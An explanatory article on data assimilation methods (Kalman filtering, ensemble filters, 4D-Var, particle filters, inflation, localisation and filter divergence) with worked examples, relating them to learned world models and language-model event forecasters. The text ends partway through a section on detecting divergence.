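# Data assimilation for AI forecasters and learned world models

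## What is data assimilation, and what would it correct in an AI system?

Data assimilation is a family of statistical methods for estimating the present state of a changing system. They combine a model's forecast with new observations, weighting each by its uncertainty. Weather services developed most of these methods, and ocean and climate centres now depend on them too. The *state* is the set of numbers that describe the system at one moment. For the atmosphere, these are the temperature, wind, pressure and humidity at every point of a three-dimensional grid, and no instrument measures most of them directly. Some AI systems face a similar problem. A robot has to keep track of objects outside its camera's view, and a language model that forecasts elections has only scattered reports about the state of a campaign.

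### Why forecasts drift, and how observations correct them

A weather model computes tomorrow's weather from today's, so every forecast needs an estimate of today's weather. Bannister (2023), in *Data assimilation as a scientific tool for weather forecasting and beyond*, points out that this estimate is hard to make because the atmosphere fills about 5 billion cubic kilometres. In 1922, Lewis Fry Richardson showed how badly a poor estimate can affect a forecast. His hand-calculated six-hour forecast for two points in central Europe gave a pressure change of 145 millibars, wrong by two orders of magnitude, because his initial pressures and winds did not balance each other.

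Good starting values slow a forecast's drift but do not stop it, because the atmosphere is chaotic and the model is only an approximation. Carrassi, Bocquet and colleagues explain in *Data Assimilation in the Geosciences* (2017) that small errors in the starting state grow exponentially at first and level off later, and that the speed and direction of the growth depend on the day's weather. Even a forecast from a perfect starting state would drift from the real weather, because the model's grid is too coarse to represent individual clouds, some of its parameters are wrong, and its numerical scheme adds errors.

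Overwriting the model's values with measurements would not help much, because measurements contain errors and there are too few of them. Carrassi and colleagues estimate that a typical problem has around ten million observations for a state of around a billion numbers. The model has to supply the rest by carrying information from places with instruments to places without. Forecasters rely on this for the oceans and the Southern Hemisphere, where observations are sparse.

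Forecasting centres therefore run a cycle. They start the model from their latest estimate and run it forward a few hours to get the *background*, a short forecast of the state before the new observations come in. They then apply an *observation operator*, a function that computes what each instrument would measure if that state were correct. For a satellite, which measures radiation rather than temperature, the operator computes the radiation that the model's temperatures would produce. The *innovation* is the actual observation minus this prediction. The centres add a suitable share of the innovation to the background to get the *analysis*, which is the starting point for both the public forecast and the next background. The model therefore carries information from yesterday's observations into today's analysis.

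Rudolf Kalman published the standard solution for linear systems in 1960, and engineers soon used it in the Apollo navigation computer. A full Kalman filter has to store how the errors in every pair of variables vary together. For a billion variables that means about $10^{18}$ numbers, so weather centres needed approximations. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), founded in 1975, began with a scheme that relied on fixed error statistics, according to *Fifty years of data assimilation at ECMWF*. Geir Evensen proposed the ensemble Kalman filter in 1994. ECMWF adopted three-dimensional variational assimilation in 1996 and switched to the four-dimensional version, 4D-Var, on 25 November 1997. ECMWF's *Symposium* (2018) marked the anniversary of that switch.

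ECMWF's forecast record gives a rough measure of the benefit. Its forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns over the northern hemisphere stayed above a fixed accuracy threshold for 5 days in 2002 and 6.3 days in 2022. Over the same period, forecasts from ERA5, a long record of past weather for which the centre kept the model and assimilation method constant, improved only from 5.5 to 5.9 days. Better observations therefore seem to have added about 0.2 days per decade, and better models and assimilation together about 0.45 days. The comparison cannot separate the effect of better models from that of better assimilation.

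Learned weather models have not removed the need for an analysis. ECMWF's neural network, the AIFS, gains about 0.35 days over the best physics-based models on the same measure. It was trained on past analyses and starts its forecasts from new ones. The announcement of ECMWF's *Annual Seminar 2026* (2026) still describes data assimilation as the basis of all operational weather forecasting, although the programme also covers experimental systems that forecast directly from observations.

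### The Kalman update

Carrassi and colleagues write the problem as two equations. The state equation describes how the system changes from one time step to the next:

$$x_k = M(x_{k-1}, \lambda) + \eta_k$$

Here $x_k$ is the true state at step $k$, $M$ is the forecast model, $\lambda$ stands for the model's parameters, and $\eta_k$ is the *model error*, the error that the model adds in one step even when it starts from the true state. The observation equation connects the state to the data:

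$$y_k = H(x_k) + \epsilon_k$$

where $y_k$ is the list of observations, $H$ is the observation operator and $\epsilon_k$ is the *observation error*. This last term covers more than instrument noise. It includes faults in $H$ itself and mismatches of scale, as when a thermometer samples the air in one garden while the model's number is an average over a box many kilometres wide.

Since both errors are random in this formulation, Bayes' rule gives the update: $p(x \mid y) \propto p(y \mid x)\,p(x)$. The prior $p(x)$ is the background with its uncertainty, the likelihood $p(y \mid x)$ is how probable the observations would be if the state were $x$, and the posterior $p(x \mid y)$ is the analysis with its uncertainty. Kalman's equations solve this exactly when $M$ and $H$ are linear and the errors are Gaussian (bell-shaped), average zero, and do not correlate with each other or over time. The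 forecast step moves the estimate and its uncertainty forward:

$$x^b_k = M x^a_{k-1}, \qquad P^b_k = M P^a_{k-1} M^T + Q$$

The analysis step, with the time index left out, is

$$K = P^b H^T (H P^b H^T + R)^{-1}, \qquad x^a = x^b + K(y - Hx^b), \qquad P^a = (I - KH)P^b$$

The superscripts $b$ and $a$ mark background and analysis. $P$ is the covariance matrix of the estimate's errors, with variances on the diagonal and covariances elsewhere. $Q$ and $R$ are the covariance matrices of the model error and the observation error. $T$ denotes the transpose, and $I$ is the identity matrix. $K$ is the *Kalman gain*, the share of the innovation that goes into the analysis.

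With a single temperature and a thermometer that measures it directly, $H = 1$ and all the matrices become ordinary numbers. Suppose the background is 20°C with an error variance of 4, which means a typical error of 2 degrees, and the thermometer reads 23°C with an error variance of 1. Then

$$K = \frac{4}{4+1} = 0.8, \qquad x^a = 20 + 0.8 \times (23 - 20) = 22.4, \qquad P^a = (1 - 0.8) \times 4 = 0.8$$

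The analysis is closer to the thermometer reading because the thermometer is the more accurate of the two sources. The analysis variance, 0.8, is smaller than either input variance. If the two input variances were swapped, the gain would fall to 0.2 and the analysis to 20.6°C.

The formula for $P^a$ does not include the reading. A reading of 35°C would leave the same variance of 0.8, even though an innovation of 15 degrees should raise doubts about the model or the instrument. The accuracy of $P^a$ therefore depends on whether $Q$ and $R$ are right. If the model carries the temperature forward unchanged and $Q$ is 3.2, the next background has a variance of 4 again and the gain stays at 0.8. If $Q$ is far too small, the gain shrinks with each cycle and new observations have less effect. This is one cause of *filter divergence*, in which the filter's variance becomes too small and its estimates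 drift from the truth.

The gain also corrects variables that nobody observed. Suppose a second town has no thermometer and also has a background variance of 4, and the errors at the two towns have a covariance of 3 because a forecast that is too cold in one is usually too cold in the other. The gain for the second town is then $3/5 = 0.6$, so the same innovation of 3 degrees raises its estimate by 1.8 degrees and cuts its variance from 4 to 2.2. This is the main attraction of the method for any system with a large hidden state, but it is also a danger, because a wrong covariance makes the corrections to unobserved variables wrong too.

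### Three approximations for large systems

The *ensemble Kalman filter* (EnKF) replaces the covariance matrix with a set of parallel model runs, the *ensemble*. In the forecast step, each run starts from a slightly different state. When observations arrive, the filter estimates $P^b$ from the variances and covariances among the runs and applies the Kalman update to every run. In the standard version, each run receives its own copy of the observations with random noise of variance $R$ added. In the thermometer example, updating all the runs with the identical reading would shrink their variance to $0.2^2 \times 4 = 0.16$. The noise adds $0.8^2 \times 1 = 0.64$, which brings the variance to the correct 0.8. According to Carrassi and colleagues, about 100 runs are enough in many applications. The EnKF lets the model be nonlinear, but its update uses only a mean and a covariance, so it is exact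 only for Gaussian errors. It also assumes that the ensemble is large enough to estimate those covariances. A hundred runs produce many false correlations between distant places, so practitioners suppress these correlations (*localisation*) and usually also enlarge the variance a little (*inflation*).

*4D-Var* treats the update as an optimisation problem. It searches for the starting state $x_0$ whose model trajectory best fits both the background and all the observations in a time window, by minimising

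$$J(x_0) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_0 - x^b)^T B^{-1}(x_0 - x^b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k d_k^T R_k^{-1} d_k, \qquad d_k = y_k - H_k(M_{k:0}(x_0))$$

Here $B$ is the background's error covariance, $M_{k:0}$ runs the model from the start of the window to time $k$, and $d_k$ is the misfit to the observations at that time. For the single thermometer, $J$ reduces to $\tfrac{1}{2}(x-20)^2/4 + \tfrac{1}{2}(x-23)^2/1$, which is smallest at 22.4, the same answer as the Kalman filter. ECMWF began with a 6-hour window and later extended it to 12 hours. The optimiser needs the gradient of $J$, which forecasting centres compute with an *adjoint model*, a companion program that traces sensitivities backwards in time. Adjoint models are laborious to write and maintain. Standard 4D-Var assumes that errors are Gaussian and that the model has no error within the window. Weak-constraint 4D-Var allows for model error and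 adds a penalty for it. ECMWF runs an ensemble of 4D-Var analyses with perturbed inputs to estimate how uncertainty changes with the weather.

A *particle filter* keeps many candidate states, or particles, and reweights them by how well they fit the observations. If three equally likely candidates are at 18, 20 and 22°C and the thermometer reads 23, the Gaussian likelihood gives the candidate at 22 about 98% of the weight, the one at 20 about 2%, and the one at 18 almost none. The weighted mean is just under 22. With thousands of candidates drawn from the background distribution, it would approach 22.4. Most versions then copy the high-weight candidates and discard the low-weight ones before the next forecast. The method assumes no particular shape for the distribution, and neither the model nor the observation operator has to be linear. It does need a computable likelihood and some candidates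 already near the truth. With many variables, nearly all the weight tends to fall on one candidate. ECMWF notes that a state of around a billion numbers restricts global forecasting to methods that assume Gaussian errors and only weak nonlinearity.

### World models and event forecasters

A *world model* is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, often given an agent's actions. The term is loose. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that people apply it to video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions together. Zhu's formal setting is very close to data assimilation:

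$$s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t, e), \qquad o_t \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, e)$$

These are the state and observation equations in probabilistic form, where $s_t$ is the state and $o_t$ is the observation. They add the agent's action $a_t$ and the environment $e$, such as a particular kitchen, which the agent may not be able to identify. When the agent knows both distributions, it can track the state by alternating prediction and update steps. Zhu presents the Kalman filter and the particle filter as two ways to compute these steps.

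Many world models already contain a learned counterpart of the analysis step. *A Comprehensive Survey on World Models for Embodied AI* (2025) describes the usual parts: a dynamics prior, which predicts the next internal state from the last one and the action; a filtering posterior, which also uses the new observation; and a likelihood, which maps the internal state back to an observation. Training rewards the model for reconstructing observations accurately and keeps the posterior close to the prior. The prior corresponds to the background, the posterior to the analysis, and the map back to observations to the observation operator. These models usually lack a $Q$ and an $R$ that an engineer could inspect and change. Instead, the network learns from its training data how far to move towards an observation, and this weighting may not stay right when new data differ from the training data.

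The internal state, or *latent* state, also differs from the true state. Zhu describes it as a summary of past observations and actions that need not match the environment's state one-to-one. In the extreme case, a network that encodes every history as the same constant predicts its own next latent state perfectly while holding no information about the world. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) therefore redefines state estimation for these models as the question of whether the latent state holds enough information to predict the outcomes that matter. A meteorologist can say that a temperature is probably within 2 degrees of the truth, but error variances are much harder to choose for a latent coordinate, which has no unit and no true value to compare with.

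An *event forecaster* is an AI system, usually a language model with search, that gives probabilities for events. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes one with a written belief state, which contains a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence for and against, and open questions. The language model revises this belief state over up to ten steps as search results come in. Murphy calls the procedure Bayesian-inspired rather than Bayesian because the language model makes each update without an explicit likelihood.

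The state in such a system is the situation that will decide the outcome, such as how many legislators support a bill today. It is easy to confuse with the probability that the bill passes, which depends on the forecaster's estimate of that number and on the predicted change in it before the vote. An observation operator would have to give the chance of seeing a particular newspaper report if 48 legislators supported the bill and the chance if 52 did, and no physical law supplies those probabilities.

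| | Weather forecasting | Robot world model | Event forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Temperature, wind, pressure and humidity on a grid | Positions, motions and properties of objects, which the latent state summarises | The situation that decides the outcome, such as support for a bill |
| Dynamics | A physics-based or learned weather model | A learned prediction of the next state, given an action | Expectations about how the situation will develop, mostly implicit in the language model |
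| Observation | Satellite, balloon and station readings | Camera images, touch and joint sensors | News reports, polls, market prices |
| Observation operator | Radiation formulas and interpolation | A decoder from latent state to image, where the model has one | The chance of a given report in a given situation, seldom explicit |
| Observation error | Instrument noise, mismatch of scale | Blur, glare, hidden objects | False, slanted or repeated reports |

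An AI forecaster may also lack the assimilation cycle. *AlphaBet* (2026), which adapts Murphy's forecaster as a baseline for its own system, starts a new belief for each pair of question and date and carries nothing over from the previous date. In data assimilation terms, each date has an analysis but no background.

### Calibration

A forecaster is *calibrated* when its stated uncertainty matches how far, or how often, its forecasts are wrong. For a quantity such as temperature, the stated uncertainty is an error bar. In an ensemble it is the *spread*, the standard deviation of the runs, which Carrassi and colleagues treat as the natural measure of the error in the ensemble mean. Checking calibration takes many forecasts. If the spread is typically 2 degrees, the root-mean-square error of the mean should also be about 2 degrees. A spread of 1 degree with an error of 2 means the ensemble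 is overconfident. The true temperature is unknown, so forecasters compare their forecasts with observations and allow for the observations' own error. In the thermometer example, the innovations should therefore have a variance of about $4 + 1 = 5$ over many cycles.

For events the stated uncertainty is a probability, and about 70 of every 100 events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 70% should happen. *Calibration error* measures the departure from this. A common version sorts $N$ forecasts into groups of similar probability and computes

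$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar{p}_b - \bar{o}_b \rvert$$

where group $b$ holds $n_b$ forecasts, $\bar{p}_b$ is their average probability and $\bar{o}_b$ is the fraction of the events that happened. The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between each probability $p_i$ and its outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - o_i)^2$$

A perfect forecaster has a Brier score of 0, and one that always answers 50% has a score of 0.25. Murphy mostly reports the Brier Index, $100 \times (1 - \sqrt{\text{Brier score}})$, on which those two forecasters score 100 and 50.

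A forecaster can have zero calibration error and still have a poor Brier score. Suppose it gives 80% to each of 100 events and 60 of them happen. Its calibration error is 0.2 and its Brier score is 0.28, worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time. If it had given 60% to each event, its calibration error would have been zero, but its Brier score would still have been 0.24 because it could not tell which events would happen. Correcting its overconfidence can therefore lower its Brier score from 0.28 to 0.24, but lowering it further takes better information about the world.

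### A wrong present and wrong rules

A calibrated, well-tuned filter can still start from a wrong estimate of the present or use a model whose rules of change are wrong, and these two faults behave differently. In the thermometer example, suppose the gain is still 0.8 and the readings are right on average. If the model's rules are correct but the starting estimate is 3 degrees too cold, the error falls to 0.6 degrees after one analysis, 0.12 after two and 0.024 after three. Forecasts at every range improve as this error shrinks.

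Now suppose the air warms by 1 degree per step while the model holds the temperature constant. Eventually, each background is 1.25 degrees too cold and each analysis is 0.25 degrees too cold. A forecast ten steps ahead is then 10.25 degrees too cold, however many more observations are assimilated, but anyone who checks only the analyses will think the system works well. The innovations average 1.25 degrees instead of zero, which can be a sign of model error, although in real systems a faulty instrument can also cause a persistent innovation. ECMWF had this problem in the stratosphere, where systematic model errors caused persistent temperature drifts until weak-constraint 4D-Var accounted for them.

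Zhu treats the two faults as separate problems with separate literatures. In state estimation the dynamics are known, while in system identification they have to be learned. *Auto-differentiable data assimilation* (2026) proposes learning the state and the model's parameters together, along with the filter's settings, from noisy, partial observations. These settings control how much weight the forecast gets relative to the observations.

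A change in the world can leave an AI system with a wrong estimate of the current state, a wrong model of how things behave, or both. If someone moves a mug while a robot's camera points elsewhere, the robot has the wrong location for it until it gets a clear view. If someone fills the mug, it will also slide and tip differently, and a model that learned from empty mugs will keep mispredicting its motion however often the robot looks. Similarly, an event forecaster that missed a candidate's withdrawal can correct its estimate once it gets the news, but if it learned how polls relate to results under an old voting system, it has to relearn that relationship. Machine-learning researchers call both kinds of change *distribution shift*, a term for any change that makes new data differ from the training data.

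What counts as part of the state is partly a choice. If an engineer adds the mug's weight to the list of state variables, an ordinary filter can estimate it from how the mug moves, just as it estimated the temperature of the town without a thermometer. Zhu's formulation allows for this by keeping a joint uncertainty over the state and the environment. This approach works only for changes that a listed variable can express, and someone has to think of that variable beforehand.

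## Why does a filter stop listening to observations?

Filter divergence begins when a filter's estimated variance is too small. The gain, which sets the weight given to observations, is then also too small. Each analysis narrows the variance further, and the estimate can drift away from the truth while the stated uncertainty keeps falling. Li, Gelb and Lee (2025), in *Structurally informed data assimilation in two dimensions*, describe the same sequence in ensemble filters, where the spread shrinks over time and new data have less and less effect on an "overly confident" background.

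### A worked example

Suppose a filter tracks a single number and treats it as constant, so that $M = 1$ and $Q = 0$, but the number actually rises by 0.1 per step. Observations measure it directly with an error variance of $R = 1$. The starting estimate happens to be correct, at 0, and has a stated variance of 1. With no model error, each background variance equals the previous analysis variance, and the Kalman update simply adds inverse variances:

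$$\frac{1}{P^a_k} = \frac{1}{P^a_{k-1}} + \frac{1}{R} \quad\Rightarrow\quad P^a_k = \frac{1}{k+1}, \qquad K_k = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

With these gains, the estimate after $k$ steps is the plain average of the starting value and all $k$ observations, so the oldest reading counts as much as the newest. Leaving out the noise, the estimate is

$$x^a_k = \frac{0 + 0.1\,(1 + 2 + \dots + k)}{k+1} = 0.05k$$

while the truth is $0.1k$. After 100 steps the truth has reached 10 and the estimate 5, a lag of 5. The stated standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{101}$, or about 0.1, so the error is 50 times larger than the filter's error bar. The next observation will be about 5.1 above the background, but a gain of $1/102$ turns that into a correction of 0.05. The truth moves twice as far in the same step, so the lag keeps growing.

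A common safeguard is to discard every reading more than four standard deviations from the prediction, as a suspected instrument fault. Here it would make the problem worse, because the system would by now be rejecting about 86% of the correct readings.

Inflation prevents this. If the filter multiplies its background variance by $\rho = 1.25$ before each analysis, the variance settles where the enlargement balances the reduction from the update:

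$$P^b = \rho P^a = \rho\,\frac{P^b R}{P^b + R} \quad\Rightarrow\quad P^b = (\rho - 1)R = 0.25, \qquad K = 1 - \frac{1}{\rho} = 0.2, \qquad P^a = KR = 0.2$$

The stated standard deviation is then $\sqrt{0.2}$, or about 0.45. If the lag after an analysis is $e$, the next background lags by $e + 0.1$, and the update removes a fifth of that. The lag therefore settles where $e = 0.8(e + 0.1)$, which gives $e = 0.4$.

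When the gain stays at 0.2, observation noise keeps entering the estimate and adds a variance of $KR/(2-K) = 0.11$. If the number had been constant, the filter without inflation would have been more accurate.

| After 100 steps | No inflation | Variance × 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Stated standard deviation | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Lag | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| Typical error, including noise | 5.0 | 0.52 |
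| Typical error if the truth had stayed constant | 0.10 | 0.33 |

Inflation also leaves the model as wrong as before, so a forecast ten steps ahead from the inflated filter is still 1.4 too low.

### How ensembles lose their spread

Neglected model error caused the divergence in this example. Using the same data more than once has a similar effect. In the thermometer example, one update with the reading of 23°C gave 22.4°C with a variance of 0.8. Treating the same reading as new and updating again gives 22.7°C with a stated variance of 0.44, although the actual error variance has risen to 0.84. An event forecaster would make this mistake if it counted one agency report reprinted by ten news sites as ten separate reports.

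Small ensembles understate the analysis variance even when the model and the data are handled correctly. Suppose the true background variance is 4 and the observation error variance is 1, but the ensemble estimates the background variance as 2 half of the time and 6 the other half. These estimates are right on average, but they give analysis variances of $2/3$ and $6/7$, which average 0.76 instead of the correct 0.8. Both gains are also wrong, which raises the actual error variance to 0.85 on average. The next forecast starts from an ensemble that is slightly too narrow, so the shortfall can build up over many cycles.

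Chance correlations reduce the spread further. In *Data Assimilation With An Integral-Form Ensemble Square-Root Filter*, Armstrong and Grooms (2025) estimate a covariance matrix for 100 variables from 20 samples. The estimate contains apparent correlations between distant variables, and assimilation would use them to change variables unrelated to the measurement. With 20 members, two unrelated variables typically have a sample correlation of about $\pm 1/\sqrt{19}$, or ±0.23. If the gain for the observed variable is 0.8, one observation cuts the unrelated variable's variance by about $0.8 \times 0.23^2$, or 4%. Twenty such observations leave about 40% of the variance, although they contain no information about that variable.

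An ensemble can also be too small to represent every way in which errors grow. The differences among $m$ members span at most $m - 1$ directions, and the filter cannot correct an error in any other direction. Takeda and Miyoshi (2025), in *Quantifying the minimum ensemble size for asymptotic accuracy*, measured how many members are enough in the Lorenz 96 model, a standard test case in which variables on a ring affect their neighbours:

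$$\text{rate of change of } x_i \;=\; F - x_i + x_{i-1}\,(x_{i+1} - x_{i-2})$$

With 40 variables and $F = 8$, the model is chaotic, and small errors grow in 13 independent directions. Takeda and Miyoshi observed all 40 variables, with noise standard deviations from 1 down to 0.0001. They started each run with 41 members and cut the ensemble to between 12 and 18 after 720 assimilation steps, keeping the directions with the most spread. With 14 or more members, the squared error stayed in proportion to the observation error variance. With fewer, it remained around 1 even when the observations were almost perfect. Takeda and Miyoshi used the best inflation factor up to 1.5 for each case, but inflation could not help because it only stretches the differences already in the ensemble and adds no new directions. The threshold of 14 members, one more than the number of growing directions, may not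 apply to weather centres, because they use localisation and this filter did not.

Particle filters diverge for related reasons. The tutorial *Particle Filters* lists a process model that omits some possible changes in the state, a noise setting far below the real noise, and faulty measurements such as stray radar reflections. If the model omits the change that happens, no particle moves to the true state, and reweighting cannot put one there. The tutorial's simplest remedy is to restart the filter with new particles, but this requires detecting the failure first.

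### Choosing how much to inflate

In an ensemble, multiplicative inflation moves each member $x_j$ away from the mean $\bar{x}$, and additive inflation gives each member its own random disturbance:

$$x_j \leftarrow \bar{x} + \sqrt{\rho}\,(x_j - \bar{x}) \qquad \text{or} \qquad x_j \leftarrow x_j + \xi_j, \quad \xi_j \sim N(0, Q_{\text{add}})$$

In the worked example, adding a variance of 0.05 per step would hold the gain at 0.2, just as multiplying by 1.25 does. The two methods differ when observations stop arriving. After 20 steps without data, multiplication raises the variance from 0.2 to about 17, while addition raises it to only 1.2. Multiplication is therefore risky wherever observations are patchy. Additive inflation can add variance in directions where the filter has none, but its random disturbances may not preserve the physical balances between variables, such as the one between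 pressure and wind.

Fossella, Biferale and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Scale Data Assimilation in Turbulent Models*, avoid runaway growth by inflating a variable only as much as the observations have narrowed it. After each analysis they multiply the deviations of variable $n$ by

$$g_n = \max\left(1,\; 1 + s\,\frac{P^b_{nn} - P^a_{nn}}{P^b_{nn}}\right)$$

where $s$ is a strength that they set by hand. A variable that the observations did not affect has $g_n = 1$ and gets no inflation. The strengths they needed ranged from 0.005 to 0.25, and they chose them partly to minimise the error against a known true state. That is possible in a simulation, but an operational system has no true state to tune against.

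Adaptive inflation uses the innovations instead. *Data assimilation for estimating time-varying reproduction numbers*, a paper on epidemics, describes a widely used method by Anderson that treats the inflation factor as an unknown and updates it over time. If forecasts keep missing the observations by more than their stated uncertainty allows, the factor rises. A simplified version for one variable chooses the factor that would make the average squared innovation $\overline{d^2}$ match its predicted value:

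$$\rho P^b + R = \overline{d^2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \rho = \frac{\overline{d^2} - R}{P^b}$$

In the worked example without inflation, the squared innovations average about 27 after 100 steps and the background variance is 0.0099. The formula gives an inflation factor of about 2,600, which raises the gain from 0.01 to 0.96 and removes nearly all the lag in one update. But a broken thermometer would produce the same innovations, and the filter would follow it just as quickly.

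Reducing the spread at one stage of the calculation can improve a forecast. In *Exploring Ultra Rapid Data Assimilation Based on Ensemble Transform Kalman Filter*, Kawasaki, Okazaki and colleagues (2025) studied a method that adjusts an existing ensemble forecast when new observations arrive, without running the model again. In tests on the 40-variable Lorenz 96 model, they shrank the deviations used to calculate the adjustment, which made the forecasts more accurate and left more spread in the final ensemble. They think this is probably because smaller deviations make the adjustment move the mean less and narrow the ensemble less.

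### Localisation

Inflation does nothing about false correlations, and it can enlarge their effect. *Localisation* suppresses them by multiplying each covariance by a factor between 0 and 1 that falls with distance:

$$P^b \leftarrow L \circ P^b$$

Here $\circ$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. Each diagonal entry of $L$ is 1, so the variances stay the same.

In the earlier example of two towns with one thermometer, a covariance of 3 gave the second town a gain of 0.6 and cut its stated variance from 4 to 2.2. With a localisation factor of 0.5, the covariance becomes 1.5, the gain 0.3 and the stated variance 3.55. Whether this helps depends on whether the covariance was real:

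| Second town's actual error variance | No localisation | Factor 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| True covariance is 3 | 2.2 | 2.65 |
| True covariance is 0 | 5.8 | 4.45 |

If the correlation is false, updating without localisation makes the second town's estimate worse than the background but nearly halves its stated variance. Localisation limits this damage but also discards some real information.

Localization can also upset the balance between variables. Fossella and colleagues tried it in a simplified model of turbulence, where energy passes from large eddies to small ones. Keeping only the covariances between neighbouring scales removed the false correlations, but it made the analyses physically unbalanced and increased forecast errors, so the researchers used inflation alone.

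Armstrong and Grooms point to two further problems with localisation. A satellite reading averages over a whole column of air, so it has no single location from which to measure distance. Localisation also destroys the compact form of the ensemble covariance, so updating the members takes much more computation. Localisation is also harder to apply to learned world models, because the coordinates of a latent state usually have no natural distance between them.

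### Accurate forecasts with the wrong spread

Using larger ensembles, inflation or localisation to correct the spread assumes that its errors come from sampling. Gilpin (2025), in *Inaccuracy of Ensemble-Based Covariance Propagation, Beyond Sampling Error*, found a case where the forecast step itself produces the wrong spread. The test system was a quantity carried around a circle by a wind of varying speed, for which the correct mean and variance have exact formulas. Gilpin ran up to 4,000 members forward on a grid of 200 points, using two standard numerical schemes and assimilating no observations.

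The ensemble mean was accurate to within a few per cent. The error in the variance was at least ten times larger, and it hardly changed whether the ensemble had 100 members or 4,000. This error depended mainly on the correlation length, the distance over which errors at different points resemble each other. The shorter initial correlation lengths were about two to four grid cells, and they shrank wherever the wind converged. A full Kalman covariance calculation, which has no sampling error, gave almost the same wrong variances.

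Averaging can preserve the mean while reducing the variance. One of Gilpin's schemes effectively replaces each value with a weighted average of itself and its upwind neighbour. If the mean is the same everywhere, averaging leaves it unchanged. But averaging two errors of equal variance and correlation 0.9 in equal parts leaves only $(1 + 0.9)/2 = 95\%$ of the variance, and the model repeats the averaging at every step. Inflation could correct this loss if its size were known at each place. Gilpin's other scheme kept the total variance exactly right but lost variance in some places and gained it in others, so one inflation factor for the whole grid would have increased the error in the places that had gained variance. Localisation did not help either, because the correlations between close neighbours were also wrong. A finer grid only delays the problem if the correlation lengths continue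 to shrink.

Gilpin expects the effect to be weaker in systems with diffusion, and the experiments cover only one simple kind of motion. They still show that a model's accuracy in forecasting the state is poor evidence that its ensembles will have the right spread.

### Estimates that run to infinity

In ordinary filter divergence, the estimate is wrong but plausible. In *Catastrophic filter divergence in filtering nonlinear dissipative systems*, Harlim and Majda (2010) described a more severe failure, in which the filter's values grow until the computer cannot represent them, even though the true system stays bounded. They produced it in the Lorenz 96 model with an ensemble Kalman filter and sparse observations. In *Data assimilation*, Kelly (2016) describes the standard set-up as having 40 variables, with every fifth one observed.

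Gottwald and Majda (2013), in *A mechanism for catastrophic filter divergence in data assimilation*, traced the steps in a five-variable version with six ensemble members. They observed one variable, with an error variance of only 0.01. In the run they describe in detail, the filter followed the truth closely until about time 55, although its members differed in only about two directions and the system's motion filled about four. The filter then lost the truth, and its error rose to about 18, a typical difference between two unrelated states of the system. From about time 59 the members became nearly identical in all but one direction, and by time 62 the error was infinite.

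The update for an unobserved variable $i$ explains the last stage:

$$x^a_i = x^b_i + \frac{P^b_{i1}}{P^b_{11} + R}\,(y - x^b_1)$$

If the ensemble has a variance of 0.01 in the observed variable and a false covariance of 0.05 with variable $i$, and the observation error variance is also 0.01, the gain is $0.05/0.02 = 2.5$. An innovation of 4 then moves variable $i$ by 10, possibly to a state that the real system never visits. The model's dynamics pull such a state back very quickly, and a fixed time step may be too long to follow the motion. With a step of 0.025, the simplest integration scheme multiplies a quantity that should decay at a rate of 100 per unit of time by $1 - 100 \times 0.025 = -1.5$ at every step, so its magnitude grows.

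This mechanism explains why very accurate observations make the failure more likely. Gottwald and Majda saw blow-up only when observation noise was small, whereas ordinary divergence gets worse when observations are noisy. *Controlling overestimation of error covariance in ensemble Kalman filters with sparse observations* (2011) reports the same pattern, and no blow-up when every variable was observed. The interval between observations also matters, because the model has little time to go wrong when the interval is very short, and the members spread out again by themselves when it is long.

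Blow-ups also came without an obvious build-up over many cycles. Gottwald and Majda found that each cycle had about the same chance of starting one, however long the filter had run. At the most dangerous of the three intervals they timed, the average wait for a blow-up was 3,324 cycles, so a 500-cycle test would miss the problem about 86% of the time.

An ensemble of 400 members prevented blow-up in the five-variable system, but that many would be impractical in a large system. Strong localisation also prevented it, even though the five variables really are correlated. Moderate inflation made blow-up rarer by preventing the ordinary divergence that comes first, but strong inflation made it much more common because it also enlarged the false covariances. Shorter time steps helped too. In *Low-rank statistical finite elements for scalable model-data synthesis* (2021), an extended Kalman filter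 for a model of spiral waves reached infinity after 23 steps, and a more stable integration scheme prevented this.

Numerical integration cannot be the whole explanation, however. In 2015 Kelly, Majda and Tong constructed a system and proved that the ensemble goes to infinity in it with high probability. Kelly's outline shows that the system is a rule for moving a point in a plane from one step to the next, so it has no integration scheme that could fail. *Nonlinear stability and ergodicity of ensemble based Kalman filters* (2015) mentions this result and an adaptive inflation scheme that always keeps the ensemble bounded. A bounded ensemble can still be far from the truth, so the scheme does not rule out ordinary divergence.

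Turbulence experiments by Fossella and colleagues suggest that the choice of observations can matter more than the amount of inflation. They ran a 1,000-member ensemble, and the same model, with 20 scales of motion, produced both the forecasts and the simulated truth. When they measured only two of the fast, small scales, more than 90% of runs blew up, and inflation alone could not prevent it. Bursts of energy at these scales produced large innovations, which the filter turned into excessive corrections elsewhere. Also measuring one slower, larger scale cut the failure rate to about 13%.

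In a separate test, three middle scales were measured at different intervals. The share of runs that needed inflation rose from 6% at the shortest interval to 50% at an intermediate one, then fell to zero at the two longest. Runs at the longest intervals were stable but not very useful, with a total error of about 24, compared with 5 at the shortest interval and 30 for estimates unrelated to the truth.

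### Detecting divergence

The most direct test is the ratio of spread to error, which should be 1. After 100 steps of the worked example without inflation, the spread is 0.1 and the error is 5, a ratio of 0.02. With inflation, the spread is 0.45 and the error is 0.52, a ratio of 0.86. Researchers can compute this ratio directly only in simulations, where they know the true state.

With real data, the *normalised innovation* replaces it. For $p$ observations with innovation vector $d$, the statistic is

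$$\frac{1}{p}\,d^T (HP^bH^T + R)^{-1} d$$

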